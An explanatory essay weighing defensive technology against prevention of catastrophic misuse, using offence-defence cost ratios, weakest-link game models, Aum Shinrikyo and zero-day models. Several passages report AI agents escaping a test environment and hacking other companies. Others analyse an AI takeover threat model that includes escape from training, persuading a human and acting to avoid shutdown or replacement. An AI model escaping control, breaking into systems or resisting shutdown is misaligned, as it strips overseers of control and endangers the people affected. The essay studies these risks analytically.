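# Defence or prevention: can protective technology keep up with catastrophic misuse?

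## What is the choice between defence and prevention?

Some technologies could let a small group of people do harm on a scale that used to take an army. Engineered pathogens are the standard example, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer one. A society can respond with prevention, which means stopping people from building the dangerous capability, passing it on or using it. It can also respond with defence, which means assuming that somebody will have the capability sooner or later and building things that reduce the harm, such as vaccines, air filters and software that detects intruders. Nearly every policy mixes the two approaches. People disagree about how far a society can rely on protective technology when a single successful attack would be a disaster.

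Catastrophic misuse means the deliberate use of a technology to cause deaths or damage on a scale from which recovery is slow or impossible. It differs from an accident, such as the escape of a pathogen from a laboratory, because it is intentional, and from most terrorism because of its scale. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses the group that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. He writes that neither this group nor the other attackers he lists used a contagious agent, because they could not make or obtain one. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg call the danger from a small group that wants widespread damage a "malicious risk". They count groups of up to roughly a hundred thousand or a million people as small, but they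 expect many plausible cases to need far fewer, such as one person, a company or a military unit.

### From first resort to last

Harm of this kind develops in stages, and people can intervene at several of them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence: a capability is developed, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, that use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. In one of the paper's examples, a criminal uses an AI model to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The model's developer could have declined to build a model that would do this, or could close the criminal's account. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, and let only a few of them open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents placed among the real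 ones would make the stolen files less useful.

The same line, from first resort to last, runs through biology.

| Step | Biology | AI and software |
|---|---|---|
| Not building | Scientists forgo an organism they judge too dangerous to create | A company declines to train a model with a harmful skill |
| Restricting access | Firms that make DNA to order screen their orders | A company releases a model in stages, or only through its own servers |
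| Blocking an attack | Filters and ultraviolet lamps clean indoor air | Defenders find and repair flaws before attackers use them |
| Limiting the damage | Early detection, treatments and vaccines | Organisations warn one another, so that fewer fall to the same attack |
| Recovering | Food stores help survivors to rebuild | Hospitals have backup power, and cities rehearse restarting the grid |

Prevention covers decisions not to build a capability, restrictions on access to it, and laws and penalties that stop people who already have it from using it. Keeping a capability from spreading is usually called nonproliferation. Counter-technology detects, blocks or limits attacks made with such a capability. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it.

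Researchers draw the line between defence and prevention in different places. Bernardi and colleagues count criminal penalties as a way of adapting to a capability, because penalties leave the capability untouched. They use "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use it for humanity's chance of surviving a catastrophe that has already become global. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also concede that the boundaries are not crisp. One reason is that a good defence can prevent some attacks, since an attacker who expects to fail may never try. Military strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment.

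### The offence–defence balance

Whether counter-technology is a good bet depends partly on what it costs to attack and what it costs to defend. Students of war have argued over this comparison for decades. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance, for states fighting over land, by setting the forces an attacker needs to take territory against the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. For misuse of technology, a simpler ratio will do:

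offence–defence balance = cost of a given attack ÷ cost of defending against it

Suppose a bank spends $10 million a year on securing its systems, and breaking in would take a thief $40 million worth of effort. The ratio of the thief's cost to the bank's is 4, which favours the bank. If a new tool cuts the thief's cost to $1 million and the bank's spending stays the same, the ratio drops to 0.1.

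Strictly, "offence-dominant" describes a ratio below one, where attacking is cheaper than defending, but few writers use it that way. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, observes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he applies the term whenever attack is easier than usual. One of his measures is the advantage in resources that an attacker needs for a given chance of success, which affects how much a shift in power matters. In his example, one state is twice as strong as another, and their positions then reverse. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, neither state can conquer the other before or after the reversal. If it needs only one and a half times, the stronger state can conquer the weaker one, so the reversal changes which state is in danger.

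Van Evera also thought that offence dominance was "more often imagined than real". His evidence concerns invasions, so it does not show whether the same is true of pathogens or software, but it is a reason to ask anyone who calls a technology offence-dominant what they are comparing it with.

The cost ratio also has limitations. A ratio below one need not mean that defence fails, because a government can outspend a small group of terrorists many times over. The ratio also leaves out time. A vaccine that costs a few dollars a dose does not help people who fall ill before it exists. And "a given attack" has to mean an attack that does a given amount of damage. Otherwise a hospital's backup generator would not count as an improvement, because it reduces the harm from an attack on the power grid without making the attack more expensive. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio,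 Clare and colleagues, 2026) avoids this last problem by defining a shift towards defenders as one that makes attacks either costlier or less consequential.

### Two ways in which AI enters

AI can be a tool for misusing something else, such as biology or software. It can also be a threat or a defender in its own right. Amodei separates AI as a tool from AI as a threat with a thought experiment about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The danger lies in who gives the orders if the inhabitants obey like mercenaries, but the country itself may be the danger if they have aims of their own. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish malicious use from malfunction, and count the loss of human control over AI systems as malfunction.

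When AI is only a tool, it adds to what a human attacker can do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies put extra safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. The countermeasure need not involve AI, because a mask or an air filter works equally well whether or not a chatbot helped the attacker.

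Two kinds of AI model matter for prevention: frontier models, which are the most capable at a given time, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine their behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps a frontier model on its own servers can watch for misuse, refuse requests and cut off customers. Once it publishes the parameters, it loses most of that control, and Bernardi and colleagues note that even a small team may be able to remove the built-in safeguards cheaply. Open release also has benefits, including outside scrutiny and less concentration of power in a few firms, which is partly why people disagree about it.

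An incident in 2026, though far from catastrophic, put AI on both sides of an attack and showed that a preventive measure can hinder the victim. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face wanted AI help to investigate, but safeguards meant to stop people from misusing American models for hacking got in the way, so the company turned to a Chinese model.

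When AI is used for defence, it also matters whether the AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its legitimate overseers intend. This question doesn't arise for a vaccine, which may fail or have side effects but has no goals. An AI system with the access to inspect and shut down other systems could do a great deal of damage if it were not aligned.

### The disagreement

The case for defence is that good AI can counter bad AI, and fast vaccines can counter new viruses. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, makes the AI part of this case in *The Future is for Everyone*, where he calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralisation worries him more than the specific risks other people raise. In an earlier letter, quoted by Time, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions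 can use their greater computing power to police bad actors who have less.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain who wants to speed up defensive technologies ahead of offensive ones, gives an optimistic account of a pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air within a day or so of its sequencing, and instructions for making a vaccine are expected within weeks. Two months later the outbreak is over, though Buterin does not credit the vaccine. Filtered air has already cut transmission, and enough people wear masks or stay home to push the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, below one.

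People who favour defence also object that prevention restricts legitimate users and gets harder to enforce over time. Limiting what a model knows about viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and medical researchers. Bernardi and colleagues point out that training GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and that two years later a company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. If the price keeps falling, a regulator who wants to control a fixed level of capability will have to monitor ever smaller organisations and eventually, perhaps, private citizens.

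The case for prevention is that defences cannot respond to some harms in time. Amodei argues that a biological agent spreads by itself while people have to organise a defence against it, and that the wish to kill on that scale "only has to materialize once". On the threat from AI itself, Fortune (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. After AI models had hacked other companies at least three times, Aguirre asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter than themselves, and he called on governments to help bring about a pause in advanced AI development. Buterin says the best objection he has heard is a milder version of this worry: building defences would be a fine plan if we had fifty years, but if very powerful AI is only a few years away, somebody also has to slow down the dangerous part.

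The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest, at least when they consider one domain at a time. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* reports that Zuckerberg, a leading advocate of wide access, thinks broad access to powerful systems can handle many cybersecurity threats, but wants governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment where the risk is biological. Amodei, a leading advocate of safeguards, has some hope that defence can keep pace with attack in software, but little for now in biology. Both are therefore more confident about defence in software than in biology. They still disagree about how dangerous it would be to leave the strongest systems in few hands.

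### What the dispute turns on

Much depends on how many people will attempt an attack. A defence that stops most attacks may be enough if there are only a handful of attempts, but not if there are thousands. Amodei fears that AI will give a virologist's skill to people who want to commit mass murder but have so far lacked the ability. He thinks the best objection to his view is that such people may not have the patience for months of work, or may not want a weapon that could infect them.

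Speed matters for both attackers and defenders, and two kinds of speed matter on the attacking side. The first is how fast a capability spreads from the first laboratory that has it to everyone else, which determines how long defenders have to prepare. The second is how fast the harm spreads from the first victim or computer, which determines how long defenders have to react. A defence might be fast enough to keep up with the slow spread of a capability but far too slow to contain an outbreak.

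Defences have to reach the people they are meant to protect. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. AI may speed up the invention of a remedy without doing much to speed up its adoption. Bomey and Sabin found some corporate security teams already overwhelmed by new threats and by the choice of products to counter them.

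Defence also depends on who controls the defensive technology. Zuckerberg's argument about computing power depends on the institutions with the most of it using it well. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, replied in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". Buterin prefers technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". An air filter easily meets that standard. An AI system with the power to shut down other AI systems meets it only if people can know that it is aligned, and with whom.

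## When is it true that an attacker needs only one success?

In 1984 the Irish Republican Army bombed a Brighton hotel in an attempt to kill Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister. She survived, and the group said afterwards that "we have only to be lucky once", whereas she would have to be lucky always. People who doubt that protective technology can keep up often make the same argument about pathogens and AI. Whether they are right depends on how many attempts there will be, what each side learns from a failed one, and how much damage the first success does. It also depends on how many steps the attack requires, since the attacker has to succeed at every one.

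### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a probability p of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is whatever is left over:

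P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a defence stops 99.9% of attacks, the chance that it stops all of 1,000 attempts is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

The defender can reduce either the number of attempts, n, or the chance that each one succeeds, p. Cutting the attempts from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance of at least one success to about 9.5%, and so does keeping 1,000 attempts but cutting p from 0.1% to 0.01%. Doing both lowers it to about 1%. When p is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on n times p, the expected number of successes, and either change alone cuts that from 1 to 0.1. Prevention mostly reduces n and defence mostly reduces p, so in this calculation a society can trade one for the other.

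The same effort achieves much less when the danger starts out higher. With 10,000 attempts at a 0.1% chance each, at least one success is practically certain, and a tenfold cut in either number lowers the chance only to 63%. A defender who halved the success rate would still face a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and might wrongly conclude that the work had been pointless.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a defence has a one in ten chance of containing a flaw that lets through 1% of attempts, and otherwise lets through nothing. Someone who doesn't know whether the flaw exists should still put the chance that any single attempt succeeds at 0.1%. But over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if attempts were independent, because nine times out of ten there is no flaw. If the flaw does exist, the defender should expect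 about ten successes instead of one.

### The weakest link

An attacker may also have a choice of targets. A weakest-link defence fails as a whole if any part fails. Hirshleifer (1983) introduced the term in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, with the example of an island surrounded by dikes, which is only as safe as its lowest stretch of dike. He contrasted this with the usual assumption that people's contributions to a common good add up, and with a "best-shot" rule under which only the largest contribution counts. The search for a vaccine is roughly a best-shot problem, because one laboratory's success can serve everyone.

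People tend to contribute too little to things that benefit everybody, but Hirshleifer showed that they hold back less under the weakest-link rule, because an islander who skimps on a dike cannot count on the neighbours to make up for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in laboratory experiments that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

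Unlike a flood, which rises equally against every stretch of dike, a human attacker can choose where to strike and how hard. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a contest between a defender who has to hold every front and an attacker who has to win only one. Both sides decide at the same time how much to spend on each front. The defender's chance of holding a front is its share of the total spending there, so a defender who spends three times as much as the attacker holds that front 75% of the time. If the defender outspends the attacker three to one on every front, it holds all of them 32% of the time when there are four fronts and 6% of the time when there are ten.

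In the model's equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own plan, the attacker divides its spending equally among the fronts. If there are not too many fronts, the ratio of the defender's spending to the attacker's equals the ratio of the values they place on victory. A defender who values victory five times as much as the attacker does therefore spends five times as much. It holds each front with probability 5/6, and holds all of four fronts with probability (5/6)^4, or 48%.

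With more than six fronts, the same defender sometimes gives up and spends nothing. Its expected gain is zero, because the cost of defending uses up everything it could hope to save. Clark and Konrad found that with enough fronts the defender's payoff is zero even if defence has the advantage on each one.

A society facing catastrophic misuse presumably has far more to lose than most attackers have to gain, but in the model this helps the defender less than one might hope. A defender that values victory 100 times as much as the attacker does will always fight if there are 101 fronts or fewer, but with 101 fronts it holds all of them only 37% of the time.

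### How people play the game

An attacker who needs only one success would still attack every target, because spending has diminishing returns and the first dollar spent on a target raises the chance of success more than the hundredth. A rival model assumes that whoever spends more on a target is certain to win it. In that model, the attacker should pick one target at random, and the defender, who cannot know which, should protect all the targets by unpredictable amounts or occasionally protect none.

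Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested both models on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student played one version of the game for 40 rounds, with four targets. The defender earned 200 tokens for holding all four. The attacker earned a prize for winning at least one, set at 40 tokens in half the rounds and 80 in the other half. Students met a new opponent each round, took turns as attacker and defender, and lost whatever tokens they spent.

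| Version of the game | Attacker's prize | Attacker wins (predicted) | Attacker wins (actual) | Attacks at most one target (predicted) | Attacks at most one target (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending buys a chance of winning | 40 | 52% | 51% | 0% | 54% |
| Spending buys a chance of winning | 80 | 74% | 68% | 0% | 51% |
| Higher spender always wins | 40 | 40% | 33% | 100% | 89% |
| Higher spender always wins | 80 | 69% | 68% | 100% | 81% |

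The theory predicted the winners well. Attackers won a third to two-thirds of the rounds while spending about a fifth to a half as much as defenders, which gives some idea of how large the weakest-link disadvantage can be.

The theory predicted attackers' behaviour poorly in the version based on Clark and Konrad's model. Attackers should always have gone for all four targets, but they did so in only 24% of rounds with the smaller prize and 32% with the larger one. Kovenock and colleagues suspect that people find it natural to concentrate on the one win they need. Doing so may have reduced their earnings. With the smaller prize, and leaving out attackers who spent more than twice what the theory recommends, an attack on a single target earned an average of 3.8 tokens, compared with 6.7 for an attack on all four. The difference almost disappears when those attackers are included.

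Defenders stayed closer to the theory in one respect, usually protecting either all the targets or none. But both sides tended to spend too much. In the version based on Clark and Konrad's model, with the larger prize, defenders should have broken even on average, but they spent 47% more than predicted and lost 14 tokens a round.

*A Note on a Comparison of Simultaneous and Sequential Colonel Blotto Games* (2012) raises a different problem for Clark and Konrad's model. (In Colonel Blotto games, two sides divide their forces among several battlefields.) An attacker who can choose the timing should attack the fronts one after another, so players who understood the game would never fight the simultaneous contest in the model. When the experimenters made people play it anyway, attackers concentrated on one front 30% of the time and defenders gave up 11% of the time.

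The defender's disadvantage therefore seems fairly robust, unlike predictions of where and how an attacker will strike. But the players were students playing for about $25 each, and a defender who lost a round could play the next one.

### When the attacker has to succeed every time

Most serious attacks require the attacker to complete every step in a series, called an attack chain. If there are six steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. The attacker has the weakest-link problem here, because the defender needs to stop only one step. Reducing the attacker's chance at any one step from 50% to 5% makes the whole attack ten times less likely to succeed, at about 0.16%.

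The same arithmetic applies to help from AI. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, which draws on a panel of specialists, argues that automating one part of a cyberattack may leave the attacker stuck at another part. It predicts the largest effects when new tools cover all the steps that hold attackers back. In the six-step example, a tool that made one step certain to succeed would only double the overall chance, to 3.1%. A tool that raised every step from 50% to 80% would bring it to 26%.

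But the 1.6% figure assumes that failing at any step ends the attack. If the attacker can try each step twice, the overall chance of success rises to 18%, and with three tries, to 45%. A difficult step protects people best when failure exposes the attacker or uses up something hard to replace.

It also assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, but a skilled group is likely to be good at most of them. Suppose half of all groups are competent, with a 90% chance at every step, and the other half are incompetent, with a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but the competent groups complete the six-step chain 53% of the time, so the average chance of completing it is 27%, not 1.6%. An estimate built from average difficulties can therefore greatly understate the risk.

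A chain also doesn't cancel the effect of repeated attempts. If 44 independent groups each have a 1.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about even. In the earlier formula, the chain determines p and the number of attempts is n, so anyone who quotes only one of the two slogans leaves out one of these variables.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had also tried to make biological weapons. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its programme the most extensive by a non-state group uncovered to date. By 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had relevant university training. The group attempted several releases in the early 1990s, and as far as anyone knows they harmed nobody.

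Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study based on interviews with members of the group, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of that project, so his account is not independent of it. He concludes that even if the group had overcome whatever obstacle defeated it, several others would probably have stopped it. He particularly emphasises the group's lack of hands-on knowledge, which its members' degrees did not supply. Rosenau (2001) had already concluded that a deadly attack of this kind may be much harder than some people had suggested.

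Aum's repeated attempts show what an attack chain looks like from the attacker's side and why counting attempts can mislead. The same group made all the attempts and lacked much the same skills each time, so the attempts were far from independent.

Aum's failure with biological weapons offers only limited reassurance. Bleek thinks the group's own bungling contributed as much as the difficulty of the task, and that later groups may be less inept. Aum also put its effort into chemical weapons, and killed people with them, after its leader apparently decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Defenders who block one chain still have to worry about the others. Danzig, in remarks reported in Fox News' *Study*, compared the situation to Russian roulette, where a group can keep firing blanks until "one of the chambers turns out to be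 loaded".

Persistence takes time, however, which gives the authorities more chances to notice. According to the study's rule of thumb, as quoted by Fox News, terrorists need days to make conventional bombs, weeks for chemical weapons, months for biological ones and years for nuclear ones. In 1990 police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Fearing a raid, the group dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume the biological work until 1992. The police did not know what they had interrupted. They had another chance when neighbours complained about one of the attempted releases. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

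### Is one domain enough?

A defender may have to block many chains at once. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) consider whether aligned AI systems could stop a hostile or misaligned one from taking over. They favour several overlapping layers of imperfect defence, but warn that if the attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking or manipulating people, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails, however good it is elsewhere. They call this the single domain theorem.

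The logic is hard to fault because most of the conclusion follows from the assumption that one domain is enough. Otto and SammyDMartin say they don't know how strong an attacker would have to be in a single domain, though they think an extremely deadly biological weapon might suffice. They rate biology as strongly offence-dominant and cybersecurity as moderately so, but call these ratings speculative.

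Their main illustration does not support the assumption very well. In it, an AI system escapes from where its developers are training it, persuades a person to help it, and then threatens humanity with a weapon of mass destruction. The escape requires hacking and the next step requires persuasion, so the attacker needs to succeed in more than one domain. This is a rather short attack chain, and blocking any step would stop it.

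Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which studies national security, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about. They thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause it and that pandemics were a bigger threat. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, also made the case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, says that extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out. If the attacker's goal is extinction, then, it is far from clear that success in any one domain would be enough.

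The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that this is the wrong threshold. An AI system that had taken control would not need a single quick, lethal attack, because it could do whatever it wanted with people afterwards and take as long as it liked. The objection is fair, but it leaves open whether success in one domain would give an AI system control. A pandemic could kill a great many people without putting the attacker in charge of anything, and an AI system would still need electricity and working computers. Hacking and persuasion seem more likely to lead to control, but defenders who fail to stop the first attack may still be able to disconnect machines or warn people before later attacks succeed.

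The assumption is easier to accept if the attacker only wants to cause a catastrophe. Somebody who wants mass death does not need to control anything afterwards, and a single severe pandemic could be enough. So the theorem is most convincing for human attackers with biological weapons, although Otto and SammyDMartin were writing about AI takeover.

### When the slogan holds

The chance of at least one success is the right measure only if a single success is intolerable. A bank that faces 1,000 attempts at fraud, each with a 0.1% chance of success, should expect about one to succeed. It can absorb the loss and repair the weakness, so it cares more about its average losses than about whether it ever loses. If the harm is irreversible, the defender cannot recover and do better next time.

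Warnings from failed attempts also make a large difference. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and a probability c of leading the police to the attacker, and that otherwise the attacker tries again. Then:

P(success before arrest) = p ÷ (p + c)

With p at 0.1%, an attacker who never gives up eventually succeeds if c is zero, but succeeds only about 9% of the time if c is 1%. Arresting one attacker does not stop another, though, and ten attackers working separately, each with that 9% chance, would have a 61% chance of at least one success. To protect against all of them, defenders have to use what they learn from one attempt to block the next attacker.

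In software, one attack can warn defenders about the next. According to Golden Gate Institute, a single employee who reports a fraudulent email can lead an administrator to block the rest of the campaign. A secret flaw in a program is expensive to find, and an attacker who uses it risks revealing it. One of the panel's specialists says ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, come in bursts. Gangs rush to exploit a new weakness, run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks, and then go quiet until another weakness appears. But a warning helps only the people who receive it, so if organisations don't share what they learn, an attacker who fails against one can use the same method on another.

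The remaining condition is that nothing limits the damage after the first breach. Clark and Konrad's defender loses everything when one front falls, but real defenders can often limit the loss. If Hirshleifer's islanders built inner walls that divided the island into ten parts, one breach would flood a tenth of it, and an attacker would need ten successes to flood it all. Backup copies of data similarly limit a company's losses. A contagious pathogen is harder to contain this way because it keeps spreading from the first people infected, so the damage has no limit until something slows transmission.

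Few attacks meet all of these conditions. Organisations can mostly repair the harm from ransomware, and defenders see many of the failed attacks. A contagious pathogen released by a group that nobody has noticed comes much closer to meeting them, because the deaths are irreversible and there may be no earlier failures to learn from. The group may make few attempts, but one is enough if its chance of success is high enough.

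Takeover by AI would be irreversible almost by definition, so it matters a great deal whether failed attempts would come first. Otto and SammyDMartin think early, badly judged attempts are plausible, although a common view is that a misaligned AI system would wait until it was sure of winning. They argue that a system that expected its developers to shut it down or replace it might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, and that it might also overestimate its chances. A failed attempt would be a valuable warning if people recognised it and acted without the kind of delay the Japanese police showed in testing their samples.

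## Does defence catch up as both sides invest more?

The calculations above hold each attacker's chance of success fixed, but attackers and defenders both keep improving, often with the same tools. A program that finds software flaws helps criminals exploit them and companies repair them. Bengio and colleagues found that, up to early 2026, AI had mostly made existing methods of cyberattack faster or larger in scale rather than creating new ones. If both sides simply get more of what they already had, it is unclear whether either gains an advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later, at least in invasions and in one kind of cyberattack.

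### Why the amount of spending matters

Their starting point is a contest success function, a rule that gives the result an attacker can expect for any combination of investments:

expected success = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, in money, soldiers or hours of work. The measure of success might be territory captured, computers broken into, or whether the attack worked.

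Some older definitions of the offence–defence balance assume that only the ratio of investment in attack to investment in defence matters, so that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million will just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the counterexample of a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border achieves little, because the attacker can go through the gap. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as effective. They suggest that France might have done notably better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, since cost was one reason France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium.

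Their invasion model works in a similar way. The defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its troops evenly along the front. The attacker masses its troops at a few points, but only a limited number can usefully fight in one place. In their example, the front has ten points, one unit of troops fits at each, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets.

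If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses a fifth of its force, and gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units get through. With four, this falls to 0.8. With five, nothing gets through, because the defender now has half a unit at every point, enough to destroy the largest force that fits there.

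### A program with ten flaws

The cyberattack model is about zero days, software flaws that developers and users don't know about. A program has a fixed number of flaws, and each side finds a random selection of them. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it.

Suppose the program has ten flaws and each side finds each flaw with probability q, independently of the other side. The chance that the attacker has found a particular flaw and the defender has not is q(1 − q). The chance that the attacker holds at least one such flaw is:

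P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (q) | Expected number of flaws only the attacker has | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

When both sides search only a little for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker new flaws to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's argument that, for this reason, defenders who look for flaws hardly hinder attackers. Their model gives the same result when both sides search very little. But the model contains only ten flaws, and as the defender comes close to finding them all, the attacker runs out of flaws to exploit.

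Defenders are still far from safe at the turning point, q = 0.5. If both sides go from finding 10% of flaws to finding 90%, the attacker can expect to hold just as many flaws that the defender missed as before. Larger programs are worse for the defender. With 1,000 flaws and q = 0.99, the attacker can still expect to hold about ten that the defender missed.

The two sides don't have to improve equally. If the defender finds 90% of the ten flaws and the attacker only 10%, the attacker's chance of holding at least one that the defender missed falls to 9.6%. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. But Bengio and colleagues note that a lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI tools makes it hard for defenders to adopt them where reliability is essential, a problem attackers don't have.

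### Can a defender close a flaw for everyone?

The result assumes that once the defender finds a flaw, nobody can exploit it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why this is roughly true of software. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet.

Even in software, the assumption leaves out who finds a flaw first. The model treats a flaw that both sides find as harmless, even if the attacker used it for a month before the defender noticed. Suppose both sides eventually find all ten flaws and are equally likely to find each one first. The attacker will be first to at least one 99.9% of the time. Defenders can avoid this race by finding the flaws before they release the program. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their model has only one round.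 They suspect that adding more would not usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth.

Programmers also keep adding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a system in which new flaws keep arriving and AI makes discovery, attack and repair four times faster. The typical number of open flaws doesn't change, but because everything happens four times as often, a company that used to suffer one successful attack a year would suffer four.

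*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds the possibility that attackers who exploit a flaw attract others. In this model, the expected number of successful attacks stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and their repair. In a simplified example, the number of attackers using a flaw doubles every week. If the chance that the flaw is still open falls by two-thirds each week, the expected number of attacks shrinks by a third each week, towards zero. If that chance falls by only a third, the expected number grows by a third each week.

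Even after defenders find a flaw, repairing it can be slow. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) points out that they have to fix each flaw without shutting down systems that people rely on or breaking other software. Attackers, meanwhile, can concentrate on whatever defences are in place.

Outside software, the assumption often fails. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect their pattern wherever four conditions hold: full protection at a point defeats an attack there, the defender can afford full protection everywhere, the attacker can exploit gaps until then, and an attack that fails at every point fails overall. They doubt that missile defence meets these conditions. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and the defender fires one at each missile, then on average two missiles out of ten get through, and 20 out of 100. More missiles therefore hit as both sides spend more. Interceptors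 packed densely enough to stop every missile would get in each other's way.

Shevlane and Dafoe give a more everyday example. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and could offer no simple, complete remedy except to stop using master keys. Fixing a weakness that one person had found required every building's owner to decide to act and to pay for the work.

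Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work. The flaw model seems to fit pathogens poorly, because identifying a dangerous virus doesn't protect anyone from it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that HIV had no vaccine when they wrote. Even a good vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Defenders also can't easily prepare for every possible pathogen, whereas they might find all ten flaws in a program.

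Better technology may not make up for this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. The paper also warns that a lead in computing power may stop helping once a field nears a performance ceiling, where the strongest models are barely better than those everyone has. That is a problem for Zuckerberg's hope that large institutions can use greater computing power to police bad actors.

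### Has the balance changed before?

A model can show that the balance between offence and defence might shift, but history may be a better guide to whether it does. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that the balance has changed little even through technological revolutions. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet no country has gained a decisive advantage in cyberspace, and viruses and ransomware have not grown to threaten a large share of the internet economy. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which he considers in line with growth in the economy and in the share of it that is online.

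His longest series covers war deaths per head of population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. He adds that the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable change in biological attacks. He thinks anyone who predicts a radical shift from AI should therefore provide a lot of evidence.

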